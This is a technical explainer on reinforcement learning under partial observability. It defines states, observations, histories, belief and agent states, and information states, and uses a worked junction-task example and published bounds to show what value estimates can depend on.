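# Observations and agent-internal features in reinforcement learning, and what they mean for value estimates under partial observability

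## States, observations, histories and features

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent may be a chatbot, a program that plays video games or the controller of a robot arm. Its environment is whatever lies outside it and reacts to it. At each time step, the agent receives some information and chooses an action, and the environment returns new information and a number called the reward. Much of the theory concerns what the agent should do in each "state" and how much reward it can expect from then on.

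Researchers use the word "state" for at least three things: the condition of the environment, the sensor reading that reaches the agent, and the activations inside the agent's neural network (the numbers that its units output). The first two coincide in tic-tac-toe, where the player sees the whole board, but differ in poker, where the opponent's hand is part of the environment's condition but hidden from the player. An agent can act only on what has reached it. A forecast of reward made from a sensor reading estimates a different quantity from one made from the environment's full condition, so calling both inputs "the state" makes it unclear which quantity is being estimated.

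Recent texts shift between different senses of "state". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent–environment loop in which the environment gives the agent the state at every step, but the same chapter adds that real agents often do not observe the full true state. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, lists robot joint angles, pixel inputs and dialogue histories as examples of a "state space", though joint angles describe a physical condition, pixels are the output of a camera or screen, and a dialogue history records the whole conversation so far. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the state belongs to the agent and consists of its location, speed and direction, whereas *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) stresses that states are properties of the environment, not the agent.

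"Hidden state" can mean either the part of the environment that the agent cannot see or the memory of a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its own output back in at the next step. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the phrase for the network's memory in a passage about agents that lack access to the environment's state. The notation is unreliable too. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, warns that the symbol *s*, for state, sometimes appears where the symbol for an observation would be more accurate.

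*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate names for the environment's state, the observation and the agent's internal state. More exactly, the environment state is everything about the environment that, together with the agent's action, fixes the probabilities of what happens next. An observation is what the environment sends the agent at one time step. A feature is a quantity that the agent computes from its inputs using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so retraining the agent changes its features. Retraining may also lead the agent to different places, and so to different observations, but the same action in the same environment state still produces each observation with the same probability as before.

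This presupposes a boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensing hardware therefore usually count as environment, even though they are inside the robot's body.

### When the agent sees everything

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards and one function that gives the probability of each next state *s′* and reward *r* after action *a* in state *s*:

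p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{S(t+1) = s′, R(t+1) = r | S(t) = s, A(t) = a}

In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects empty cans, and the state is its battery charge, either high or low. If the robot searches for cans on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β; otherwise it runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Given the current charge and the robot's action, earlier events don't affect these probabilities. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto treat as a requirement on the state more than on the process. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A thrown ball's position alone doesn't meet this requirement, but its position and velocity together come much closer.

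What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When every episode ends, γ can be 1, and the return is then the undiscounted sum of rewards.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance:

π(a | s) = Pr{A(t) = a | S(t) = s}

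The value function gives the return to expect from a state if the agent keeps to a certain policy:

v_π(s) = E_π[G(t) | S(t) = s]

The subscript matters because a state has a value only under a particular policy. For example, a robot's low-battery state has a different value if its policy is to recharge than if its policy is to keep searching.

### When it does not

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps the environment state and takes away the agent's view of it. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write the model with a single function for the next environment state and the next observation Y:

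P(s′, y | s, a) = Pr{S(t+1) = s′, Y(t+1) = y | S(t) = s, A(t) = a}

A reward function and a distribution over starting states complete the definition. Many authors split P into a rule for the next state and a separate rule for the observation. Some also make the observation depend only on the current state, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state. Partial observability means that the current observation does not determine the environment state.

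What the agent has to go on is then its history, the full sequence of observations and actions so far:

H(t) = (Y(0), A(0), Y(1), A(1), …, A(t−1), Y(t))

A history includes the agent's own actions because an action may change a part of the environment that no observation shows. The agent can then know of the change only by remembering what it did, as Baisero explains in the university lecture *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*.

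Policies and values can be defined with the history in place of the state. The policy becomes π(a | h), and the value of a history is v_π(h) = E_π[G(t) | H(t) = h]. Baisero points out that treating each history as a state turns the POMDP into an MDP, to which all the usual theory applies. In practice, though, the number of possible histories grows too quickly. With two actions and two observations, it quadruples at each step and reaches about a million after ten steps. An agent will hardly ever meet the same long history twice, so it has little chance to learn from experience what follows it. At the other extreme, a reactive policy uses only the current observation.

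### Summaries of the history

Between these extremes lie summaries. The classical one is the belief state, the probability of each environment state given the history, b(s) = Pr{S(t) = s | H(t)}. After action *a* and observation *y*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) P(s′, y | s, a) / Σ_x Σ_s b(s) P(x, y | s, a)

The numerator is the probability that the environment moved to s′ and sent y. The denominator sums this probability over every state x the environment might have moved to, which gives the total probability of y. Dividing by this total makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

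Sutton and Barto, in the lecture slides *Partial Observability*, give an example with four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3, and the goal in cell 2. The agent can move left or right, stays put if it runs into a wall, and observes only whether it is at the goal. When it reaches the goal, it is moved at random to cell 0, 1 or 3, so its belief over the four cells is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). If it then moves right and does not see the goal, it cannot have been in cell 1. It has either moved from cell 0 to cell 1 or stayed in cell 3, so the belief becomes (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). If it moves right again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent now knows it is in cell 3, although neither observation alone could identify its cell.

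The belief state has one number per environment state however long the episode runs, and an agent that has it can discard the history without losing anything. But updating it requires P, the environment's probabilities. An agent that has to learn from experience does not know P, so it cannot simply run a learning algorithm on belief states, as *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) explains. Even when P is known, the update becomes computationally demanding as the number of environment states increases. Sutton and Barto advise against the approach for artificial intelligence.

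The more general idea is the agent state, a summary that the agent carries from one step to the next and acts on. In the notation of Sinha and Mahajan, with Z for the agent state, Y for the observation and A for the action, it follows the rule

Z(t+1) = φ(Z(t), Y(t+1), A(t))

and starts from some function of the first observation. The function φ can be almost anything. It may keep the last few observations and actions and drop the older ones, a method that practitioners call frame stacking. It may be a recurrent network, with Z as the network's memory. Sinha and Mahajan count the belief state as a special case too, with Bayes' rule as φ, whereas the 2025 paper on Q-learning reserves the term for updates that do not need a model of the environment. The wider usage seems more convenient, provided one remembers that a learning agent cannot normally compute the belief. *Policy Gradient Methods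 for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a chatbot as an example: its agent state might hold the user's intent and the things already mentioned, and each new message updates it. In that paper the agent learns the update as well as the policy; in the Q-learning paper someone fixes φ in advance.

The rule for Z does not guarantee a good summary of the history, so an agent state may omit information the agent will need. An agent state that predicts the reward and the next agent state as accurately as the full history does is called an information state.

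Sutton and Barto's own vocabulary deserves a word, because so much of the field learned it from them. In their early chapters the agent receives "some representation of the environment's state", and they allow that parts of a state may come from memory or be "entirely mental or subjective". Section 17.3, near the end of the book, separates the pieces. The environment now sends out only observations, and a state is a function f of the history. They call it a Markov state if any two histories with the same f also give the same probabilities for the next observation, whatever the action:

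f(h) = f(h′) implies Pr{Y(t+1) = y | h, a} = Pr{Y(t+1) = y | h′, a}

For computational reasons, they then ask for a step-by-step update, which is the same function as φ written with a different letter, and they accept states that satisfy the condition only approximately. The crudest of these is the latest observation alone. So in section 17.3 "state" refers to something on the agent's side, and the environment's condition is called the "latent state" and has its own symbol. The quantum-technology paper instead uses "state" for the environment's condition. Both usages are correct, but a reader who moves between the two needs the longer names.

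### Two meanings of "feature"

"Feature" has an ambiguity of its own. In linear value estimation, a designer describes each state *s* by a list of numbers x₁(s), …, x_d(s), and the estimated value is a weighted sum of them:

v̂(s, w) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + w_d x_d(s)

Sutton and Barto call the list the feature vector of *s*. Training adjusts the weights w but not the features. In one of their examples, a random walk over 1,000 positions, the features sort the positions into ten groups of 100. All the positions in a group have the same features, so they receive the same estimate even though their true values differ, and more training does not change this.

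In a neural network, the features are the activations of the hidden units, which lie between input and output. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Training changes the weights, so the same observation can produce different activations at different times. Sutton and Barto describe this as a way to create features automatically rather than by hand. A designer who knows the task can write features x(s) as a function of the environment state, but a network receives only observations, perhaps together with its previous agent state, and cannot recover information about the environment state that those inputs do not determine.

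It is best to keep the word for the second kind. A fixed description x(s) is more like an observation, because the learning algorithm receives it and cannot change it. Sutton and Barto draw this parallel when they say that if the formula for the estimate ignores a state variable, the effect is the same as if the agent could not observe that variable. It is harder to say whether the parallel holds when the features change during training. In these terms, the agent state consists of the features that the agent carries over to the next step. A network also computes many other features that it uses once and discards.

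### The junction task

A three-step task can illustrate all of these quantities. A prize lies to the left or right of a junction, with probability 1/2 each, and does not move.

- **Step 0, the start.** The agent either looks or waits. The observation is the same wherever the prize lies.
- **Step 1, the corridor.** An agent that looked now sees a sign that correctly names the prize's side. An agent that waited sees no sign. Either way, it can only go on.
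- **Step 2, the junction.** The observation is always blank. The agent turns left or right, receives +1 if it turned towards the prize and −1 if it did not, and the episode ends.

All other rewards are zero and there is no discounting, so the return of an episode is simply its last reward.

Baisero discusses a well-known problem related to the junction task, called Heaven/Hell, in which one of two exits is good and the other bad. The agent has to turn back to find out which is which and memorise the answer before leaving. He describes that policy as easy to carry out but "deviously hard to discover". The junction task requires no detour, and the agent loses no reward by looking.

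The environment state consists of the agent's position and the prize's side, which makes six states before the episode ends. Whether the agent looked is part of the history but not of the environment state at the junction, because the sign is gone by then and nothing that happens later in the environment depends on the agent having looked.

The reference policy looks at the sign half the time and waits the other half. At the junction, it turns to the side the sign named if it looked, and left if it waited. The best policy would always look, but this one is useful because it brings the agent to the same blank junction with different histories.

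The belief starts at 1/2 for each side. If the agent looks, a sign that reads "left" has probability 1 when the prize is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, so Bayes' rule gives (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1 for the left. If the agent waits, it sees no sign in either case, so the belief does not change. The blank observation at the junction has probability 1 whichever side the prize is on, so it does not change the belief either.

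| History at the junction | Probability of this history | Belief that the prize is left | Turn | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked, sign read "left" | 1/4 | 1 | left | 1 |
| looked, sign read "right" | 1/4 | 0 | right | 1 |
| waited, no sign | 1/2 | 1/2 | left | 0 |

After either sign, the agent always turns the correct way, so the value is 1. After waiting, it receives 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. This value is an average over the two places where the prize may be, and no single episode returns 0. Turning right instead would not improve the value.

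An agent state with three possible values, "left", "right" and "none", is enough to follow the reference policy. φ starts it at "none", sets it to "left" or "right" when a sign appears, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If φ instead keeps only the latest observation, the agent state at the junction is blank in all three cases.

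## What an agent can condition on

An agent that keeps only the latest observation has to turn the same way after every history at the junction, or leave the turn to chance. More training does not help it. An agent's action can depend only on its history, its trained parameters and any random numbers that it draws for itself. With θ for the parameters and U(t) for the random draws so far,

A(t) = g(H(t), θ, U(t))

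The environment state is absent from this formula because it affects the action only through the observations it has already produced. Rewards can also provide evidence about the state. Researchers who study learning in POMDPs often let actions depend on past rewards, and Sinha and Mahajan point out that this amounts to treating the reward as part of the observation. In the junction task, the only informative reward arrives after the last action, so conditioning on rewards makes no difference.

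### Features cannot add evidence

Information theory gives a way to measure how much an agent can know about the environment state. The entropy of a variable, −Σ p log₂ p over its possible values, measures uncertainty in bits. The prize's side has an entropy of 1 bit, since left and right each have probability 1/2. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces the entropy of X. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, use these quantities to work out what an agent should learn and remember. One of their tools is the data-processing inequality, which for the environment state S, the history H and the agent state Z becomes

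I(S(t); Z(t)) ≤ I(S(t); H(t))

The proof is short. For given parameters, the agent computes Z from H, perhaps with the help of random draws. Those draws can affect the environment only through the agent's actions, and the history records the actions. So anyone who has the history learns nothing more about S from Z, which means that I(S; Z | H) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information says that

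I(S; H) + I(S; Z | H) = I(S; Z) + I(S; H | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, so I(S; H) − I(S; Z) = I(S; H | Z). This difference measures the evidence that the agent has discarded, and it can't be negative.

Under the reference policy, the history shows which side the prize is on in half of all episodes and gives no information about it in the other half, so it provides 0.5 bits on average. Different agent states preserve different amounts of this information.

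| What the agent carries to the junction | Bits about the prize's side |
|---|---|
| the full history | 0.50 |
| "left", "right" or "none" | 0.50 |
| whether or not a sign read "left" | 0.31 |
| the sign's side, or the result of a coin toss if there was no sign | 0.19 |
| whether it looked | 0 |
| the latest observation | 0 |

An agent that waited would do better to store "none" than to toss a coin and store "left" or "right" in the place meant for the sign's side. With the coin toss, its memory would always contain a side, but that side would be correct only three times in four, and the agent could no longer tell a remembered sign from a guess.

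To know more at the junction, the agent has to act differently beforehand. If it always looks, its history contains the full 1 bit. No computation on the reference policy's histories can provide that much information.

The inequality is about what information a summary contains, not how easy that information is to use. A camera image may determine the distance to a wall, yet a simple policy that takes raw pixels as input may be unable to use that distance. A feature that gives the distance adds no information to the image, but it lets the policy use what is already there. Much of what a neural network does is convert information into a more usable form in this way.

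It is a mistake to treat a feature as fresh evidence when it only reflects an observation the agent has already counted. Suppose the sign were correct only 80 percent of the time. After reading "left", the agent should believe with probability 0.8 that the prize is on the left. A unit in its network may respond whenever the sign reads "left". Counting the sign and the active unit as two independent reports would give a probability of 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. The correct probability is still 0.8, because the unit is active because of the sign.

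An agent can know more than its current observation shows. If it looked at the sign earlier and remembers it, it will turn the right way at the blank junction every time, though someone who saw only the junction would wrongly conclude that it has to guess.

### Knowledge of the situation and knowledge of the environment

So far the parameters have been fixed, but they also hold knowledge. In the junction task, they encode the rule "turn to the side the sign named", which applies to every episode, while the agent state records which side the sign named in the current episode.

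Lu and colleagues divide everything an agent stores along these lines, into three parts. The situational state summarises the agent's current situation. The epistemic state holds what the agent has learned about the environment in general. The algorithmic state holds data that the agent needs for its own computations and that does not describe the environment, such as a random choice it will keep for a while. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, make the same division but call the situational part the "aleatoric state". Both papers use "agent state" for all three parts together. Here the term is used in Sinha and Mahajan's sense, which corresponds roughly to the situational state alone.

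Lu and colleagues illustrate the division with a simplified version of DQN, a program that learned to play arcade games from screen images. Its situational state is the last few images, and its epistemic state consists of the network's weights and a store of recent experience to train on. For example, the images might show where a falling block is, while the weights reflect how blocks fall.

An agent can also act well by using knowledge of something its situational state leaves out. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free but has only a 50% chance of finishing in each step, while fast service costs $0.50 and always finishes in one step. Slow service hurts the station's reputation, so the arrival rate of new customers depends on the longest of the last dozen service times.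 The agent's situational state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's current reputation.

In simulations, Dong and colleagues' agent nevertheless learned that fast service pays in the long run. Always serving fast earns the maximum, $0.50 per step. Two simpler agents never left the slow mode. One assumed that the arrival rate would stay fixed, and the other judged fast service by the effect of using it slightly more often. The successful agent's epistemic state consisted of its estimates of future reward and a count of how often it had tried each action. It learned how reputation affects income even though it could never tell how good its current reputation was.

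The data-processing argument also applies to parameters, with the whole training experience in place of the current history. Apart from what the designer built in, the parameters can't hold more information about the environment than that experience supplied, and they usually hold much less. Lu and colleagues argue that a complex environment reveals more bits than any practical agent can keep, so the agent has to favour some kinds of knowledge over others. DQN, for example, retains information that helps it estimate the value of its actions.

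Parameters can also partly make up for missing evidence about the present. If the prize lay on the left in 90 percent of episodes, training could build this into the parameters, and an agent that waited would earn 0.8 on average by turning left. It would still have no evidence about the current episode. However, whether parameters can hold such evidence depends on how long things stay the same. If the prize stayed on one side for thousands of episodes, an agent that kept learning could store the current side in its parameters.

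### When a summary is good enough

An agent state may discard evidence without doing any harm. The two conditions on an information state, that it predict the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does, make this precise. They must hold at every time step, for every history and every action:

E[R(t+1) | H(t), A(t)] = r(Z(t), A(t))

P(Z(t+1) | H(t), A(t)) = P(Z(t+1) | Z(t), A(t))

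Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with such a state can plan as well as one that uses the full history. The proof rests on dynamic programming, which finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. For histories, the best achievable value is

V(h) = max over a of E[R(t+1) + V(H(t+1)) | H(t) = h, A(t) = a]

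After the last step there is no more reward, so V is zero for every history and trivially depends only on the agent state. Suppose the value of a history at time t+1 also depends only on its agent state. The best action at time t maximises the expected next reward plus the expected value of the next agent state. The expected reward depends on the history only through Z(t) by the first condition, and so does the distribution of Z(t+1) by the second. The value at time t therefore depends only on Z(t), and the same argument applies to every earlier step. At each step, the best action for an agent state is also the best for every history that leads to it.

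The belief state meets both conditions, but it may contain more than the agent needs. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of an environment state with two parts that evolve independently, only one of which affects the reward. That part alone is an information state. It isn't enough to predict the agent's next observation, because the observation also shows the other part. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows unpredictable images with no bearing on the task.

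In the junction task, a memory that holds "left", "right" or "none" is an information state if the agent also keeps track of the step. The latest observation alone is not an information state, because a left turn at the blank junction is worth 1 after a sign that read "left", −1 after one that read "right" and 0 after waiting. Sinha and Mahajan say that other common agent states, including those built by frame stacking and recurrent networks, are also not information states in general.

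### Policies for an agent that forgets

With an information state, a deterministic rule from agent states to actions that stays fixed over time can do as well as any policy that uses the full history. With other agent states, the best policy may need randomness or may need to change over time, as Sinha and Mahajan show with two small environments.

The first is an endless row of numbered cells, and the agent starts in cell 1. In every cell, one action gives a reward of +1 and moves the agent one cell to the right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and returns it to cell 1. The correct action is action 0 in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time, and action 1 in all other cells. The agent observes only whether its cell number is odd or even, and this observation is its whole agent state.

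There are only four fixed deterministic policies, since the agent picks one of two actions for "odd" and one for "even". The best of them always chooses action 0. It earns +1, +1 and −1, then starts again from cell 1, for a return of (1 + γ − γ²) / (1 − γ³), or about 4.0 at a discount rate of 0.9. A policy that may change with time can take the correct actions in order, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. Because the environment is deterministic, this policy earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1 / (1 − γ) = 10. In Sinha and Mahajan's simulations, the best fixed random policy did about as well as the best fixed deterministic one.

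The better policy conditions on the time. An agent can legitimately do this because the time is the length of its history, but the agent state "odd or even" does not contain the time.

The other environment has three states, which all produce the same observation. Action 0 gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and action 1 always gives −0.5. With a single agent state, there are only two fixed deterministic policies, always choosing action 0 or always choosing action 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, always choosing action 1 returns −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. The best fixed policy chooses at random, taking action 1 with a probability of about 0.39 at every step, and does better than both. Although the agent can't tell the states apart and has no clock, mixing its actions lets it sometimes take each one where it helps. Sinha and Mahajan also prove that randomness brings no further benefit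 once the policy may change with time.

These results are surprising if you know only MDP theory, where a fixed deterministic policy is always good enough. They arise because the agent forgets information. Dynamic programming replaces everything after the next step with a single number, the value of the next agent state. This works only if the next agent state keeps all the information about the future that the current one contains.

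Suppose the agent in the junction task keeps only the latest observation and plans to turn left. In the corridor, after a sign that reads "left", its expected reward is 1. One step later its agent state is blank, and the expected reward given a blank agent state is 0, because that average also includes histories in which the sign did not read "left". Calculating the value in the corridor from the value of the next agent state therefore gives 0 instead of 1.

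Sinha and Mahajan suggest thinking of the agent at each time step as a separate decision maker. These decision makers share one goal, but a later one may lack information that an earlier one had. Control theorists call this decentralised control and usually study it in teams of several agents. What one decision maker should do depends on the rules that the others follow, so choosing the best action separately for each agent state may not give the best policy overall.

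A method from decentralised control still finds the best time-dependent policy. It takes the point of view of a designer who knows the environment's probabilities and chooses the agent's rule for every step in advance. The designer sees nothing while the agent runs, but can calculate the joint probability of each environment state and agent state:

ξ(t)(s, z) = Pr{S(t) = s, Z(t) = z}

This distribution and the designer's chosen rule determine the next distribution, so dynamic programming works again, with ξ as the state. It is much more laborious than ordinary dynamic programming because the designer has to choose a complete rule from agent states to actions at each step. As with the belief state, the designer also needs the environment's probabilities.

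### Approximate information states

In practice an agent state will rarely meet the two conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore ask how much reward an agent loses if it meets them approximately. Take any model that predicts the next reward, r̂(z, a), and the next agent state, P̂(z′ | z, a), from the present agent state and action. For every history and action at time t, the errors must stay within ε(t) and δ(t):

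|E[R(t+1) | H(t), A(t)] − r̂(Z(t), A(t))| ≤ ε(t)

d(P(Z(t+1) | H(t), A(t)), P̂(Z(t+1) | Z(t), A(t))) ≤ δ(t)

Here d is a distance between probability distributions. The agent state together with the model is then an approximate information state. Let J* be the expected return of the best policy that uses the full history, and J the expected return of the policy that dynamic programming produces from the model. In the form that Sinha and Mahajan give, the result is

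J* − J ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × [ε + γ δ ρ(V)]

The terms ε and δ without a time index are discounted averages over all time steps, for example ε = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ ε(t). V is the model's value function, and ρ(V) measures how much it varies. If the distance is total variation, a common choice, ρ(V) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. A wrong prediction of the next agent state matters more when the possible next agent states differ greatly in value.

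In the junction task, let the agent state be the latest observation and the step number, and let r̂ be 0 for both turns at the junction. The reward prediction is then off by 1 after either sign. The agent state predicts its own next value perfectly, so δ = 0. The only error occurs at step 2, so ε = (1 − γ)γ² and the bound is 2γ². The actual loss is half that, γ², because the best policy earns 1 at the last step and the model's policy earns 0 on average.

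The limit is often much looser. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 0.99, so no policy can have a return above 100. A reward error of 0.01 with δ = 0 limits the loss to 2, which is useful. But if the model's values range from 0 to 100, then δ = 0.01, on a scale that goes up to 2, limits the loss only to 99, even when all reward predictions are perfect. That is almost uninformative, because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway.

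The errors also have to be small for every history, including those the agent rarely meets, whereas training normally reduces the average error on the histories that occur. The bound compares the model's policy with the best policy that uses the full history, not with the best policy that uses the same agent state. As in the row of cells, a time-dependent policy may do far better with the same agent state.

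Even so, designers can try to reduce the two errors by training a recurrent network to predict rewards and its own next state, adding the squared prediction errors to its training objective. Sinha and Mahajan report that this significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated tasks of Minigrid, a set of grid-world puzzles. The improvement held for both Q-learning on agent states and actor-critic methods, which train a policy using a learned value estimate. This is evidence that the predictions help in practice, but it does not show that the errors became small enough for the bound to be informative.

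### Longer histories and overfitting

An agent with unlimited data should remember as much as it can, but this is not always true when data is limited. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They split its loss relative to the best policy into two parts. The bias is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, because the agent state leaves something out. Overfitting is the additional loss from having too little data.

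A richer agent state can reduce the bias, but it also gives the agent more policies to choose from. With m agent states and k actions, there are kᵐ deterministic policies. Most of the paper's randomly generated test problems have two actions and five possible observations. In these problems, an agent that keeps one observation has 2⁵ = 32 policies, while an agent that keeps two has 25 agent states and 2²⁵, or about 34 million, policies. Having more policies makes it more likely that one of them looks good in the data by luck.

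For the bias, François-Lavet and colleagues compare the belief given the full history with the belief given only the agent state. If the sum of the absolute differences between the two is never more than η, and rewards lie between 0 and R, the bias is at most 2ηR / (1 − γ)³. If the data contain n examples of every combination of agent state and action, then with probability at least 1 − q the loss from overfitting is at most

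2R / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2m k^(1+m) / q) / (2n) )

This limit grows roughly with the square root of m and shrinks with the square root of n. For a data set of fixed size, n falls as m rises because the same data have to cover more combinations.

Neither formula is much use for choosing a memory length directly. With R = 1, γ = 0.9, q = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound on overfitting is about 14 for an agent that keeps one observation and 22 for one that keeps two, although no policy can lose more than 10. François-Lavet and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose, and add that such bounds are not very informative for deep networks, which often generalise well despite their many parameters.

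Another weakness of the limit on the bias is that it grows with any loss of information about the environment state. In the noisy-TV example, an agent that ignores the television may have a large η and still lose no reward. The paper partly allows for this by noting that errors in the belief matter less if the hidden states involved lead to similar rewards and observations. Approximate information states avoid the problem by measuring errors in predicted reward instead.

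In practice, François-Lavet and colleagues recommend choosing the agent state the way one chooses a model in supervised learning, by testing the resulting policies on data held back from training. This is harder than in supervised learning because the recorded episodes show only what happened under the policy that collected them. Judging a different policy requires either simulating it in a model fitted to the data or reweighting the episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them.

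## What a value can be a function of

A policy can use only what has reached the agent, but whoever evaluates the policy may work with more information than that, or with less. A value is the average return over everything that its input leaves open. If X is any variable that one could compute from the history, then

v_π(x) = E_π[G(t) | X(t) = x] = Σ_h Pr_π{H(t) = h | X(t) = x} v_π(h)

The last expression averages over all the histories that share the same x. Here x can be the belief, the agent state or the latest observation, so the value of each is a weighted average of history values. The weights depend on the policy, and they affect the average unless all the histories in it have the same value.

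### Histories

The values of histories satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses a value in terms of the next reward and the next value:

v_π(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) [ r(h, a) + γ Σ_y Pr(y | h, a) v_π(h, a, y) ]

Here r(h, a) is the expected next reward, and (h, a, y) is the history h extended by the action a and the observation y. The equation holds for every policy because each history contains the one before it, so no information is lost between steps. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) evaluates policies with this recursion. For processes that never end, it requires γ < 1, which guarantees a single solution. In the junction task, the reference policy's value is 1 after looking and 0 after waiting, so its value at the start is their average, 0.5.

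Even a value conditioned on history averages over the hidden state. Boots and Gordon (2010) write in *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* that when the environment state is hidden, one can only hope to predict reward conditioned on history. They estimate value as a linear function of features of the history rather than the state, which also gives estimates for histories the agent has never encountered. These estimates usually satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately.

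### Beliefs

Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same optimal value, because the belief is an information state. The optimal value is therefore a function of the belief, with its own Bellman equation:

V*(b) = max over a of [ Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_y Pr(y | b, a) V*(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation y. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the value also depends on how many remain, and *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) makes that number a second input. In the junction task the agent's position already determines it.

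*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) shows that, for a task with finitely many steps, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. A complete plan for the remaining steps specifies the first action and what to do after each possible observation. If the environment is in state s, the plan has some expected return α(s). For an agent with belief b, the plan's expected return is Σ_s b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. The optimal value is the expected return of the best plan, and the maximum of several linear functions is piecewise linear and convex.

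The agent has only two plans at the junction. If b is the probability that the prize is on the left, a left turn is worth 2b − 1 and a right turn is worth 1 − 2b. The optimal value is the larger, |2b − 1|. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at b = 1/2, where the agent is most uncertain about the prize's location.

Because the optimal value is a convex function of the belief, information never lowers it on average, provided that getting the information carries no penalty. A correct sign turns a belief of 1/2 into 1 or 0 with equal probability, which raises the expected value from 0 to 1. A sign that is correct 80 percent of the time turns the same belief into 0.8 or 0.2. Both have a value of 0.6, so looking at this sign raises the expected value from 0 to 0.6.

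The number of plans grows very fast with the number of steps. With k actions, m observations and N plans for the steps after the first, there are k × Nᵐ plans in total. Two actions and two observations give 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains that an algorithm can discard any plan that is not the best at any belief, but that identifying all the useful plans is intractable. He also notes that the result for finitely many steps only partly carries over to tasks that never end, where the optimal value is still convex but may not consist of finitely many linear pieces.

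The value of an arbitrary fixed policy, however, need not be a function of the belief. Suppose the prize is on the left in 90 percent of episodes and the sign is broken, so that it shows "left" or "right" at random. The belief that the prize is on the left is then 0.9 after either reading. A policy that follows the sign earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average after "left" and −0.8 after "right". The values differ even though the belief is the same, because the policy responds to the sign's reading, which the belief leaves out. The optimal value is 0.8 after either reading, since the best policy ignores the sign and turns left. A fixed policy's value depends only on the belief if the policy chooses its actions from the belief.

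### Agent states

If the agent state z is an information state and the policy acts on it, the Bellman equation holds with z in place of the history h. Otherwise the value given z is still well defined, but it may average over histories that have different values.

The input may also contain less information than the policy's memory. Suppose the agent follows the reference policy, remembers the sign perfectly and stands at the junction, while an observer knows only whether a sign read "left". If it did, the value is 1. If it did not, the agent either saw "right", with probability 1/4 and value 1, or waited, with probability 1/2 and value 0. The value given what the observer knows is then (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) / (3/4) = 1/3. This is a correct value of the policy, though no history at the junction has a value of 1/3.

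One can restore a Bellman equation by taking the agent state and the belief together. Hauskrecht describes this for a finite-state controller, a policy with a finite set of memory states, an action for each and a fixed rule for updating them. In the notation used here, its value is

v_π(z, b) = Σ_s b(s) v_π(z, s)

where v_π(z, s) is the expected return if the agent's memory is z and the environment state is s. These numbers come from a system of linear equations, one for each pair of environment state and memory state. For a fixed memory state, the value is linear in the belief, without the bend that the optimal value has. An agent at the junction whose memory reads "right" will turn right, so its value is 1 − 2b. With the broken sign, b is 0.9 and this gives −0.8 again. The belief tells the evaluator where the prize probably is, and the memory state tells the evaluator what the agent will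 do.

### Single observations

For an agent that acts only on its current observation, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, propose the definition

v_π(y) = Σ_s Pr_π(s | y) v_π(s)

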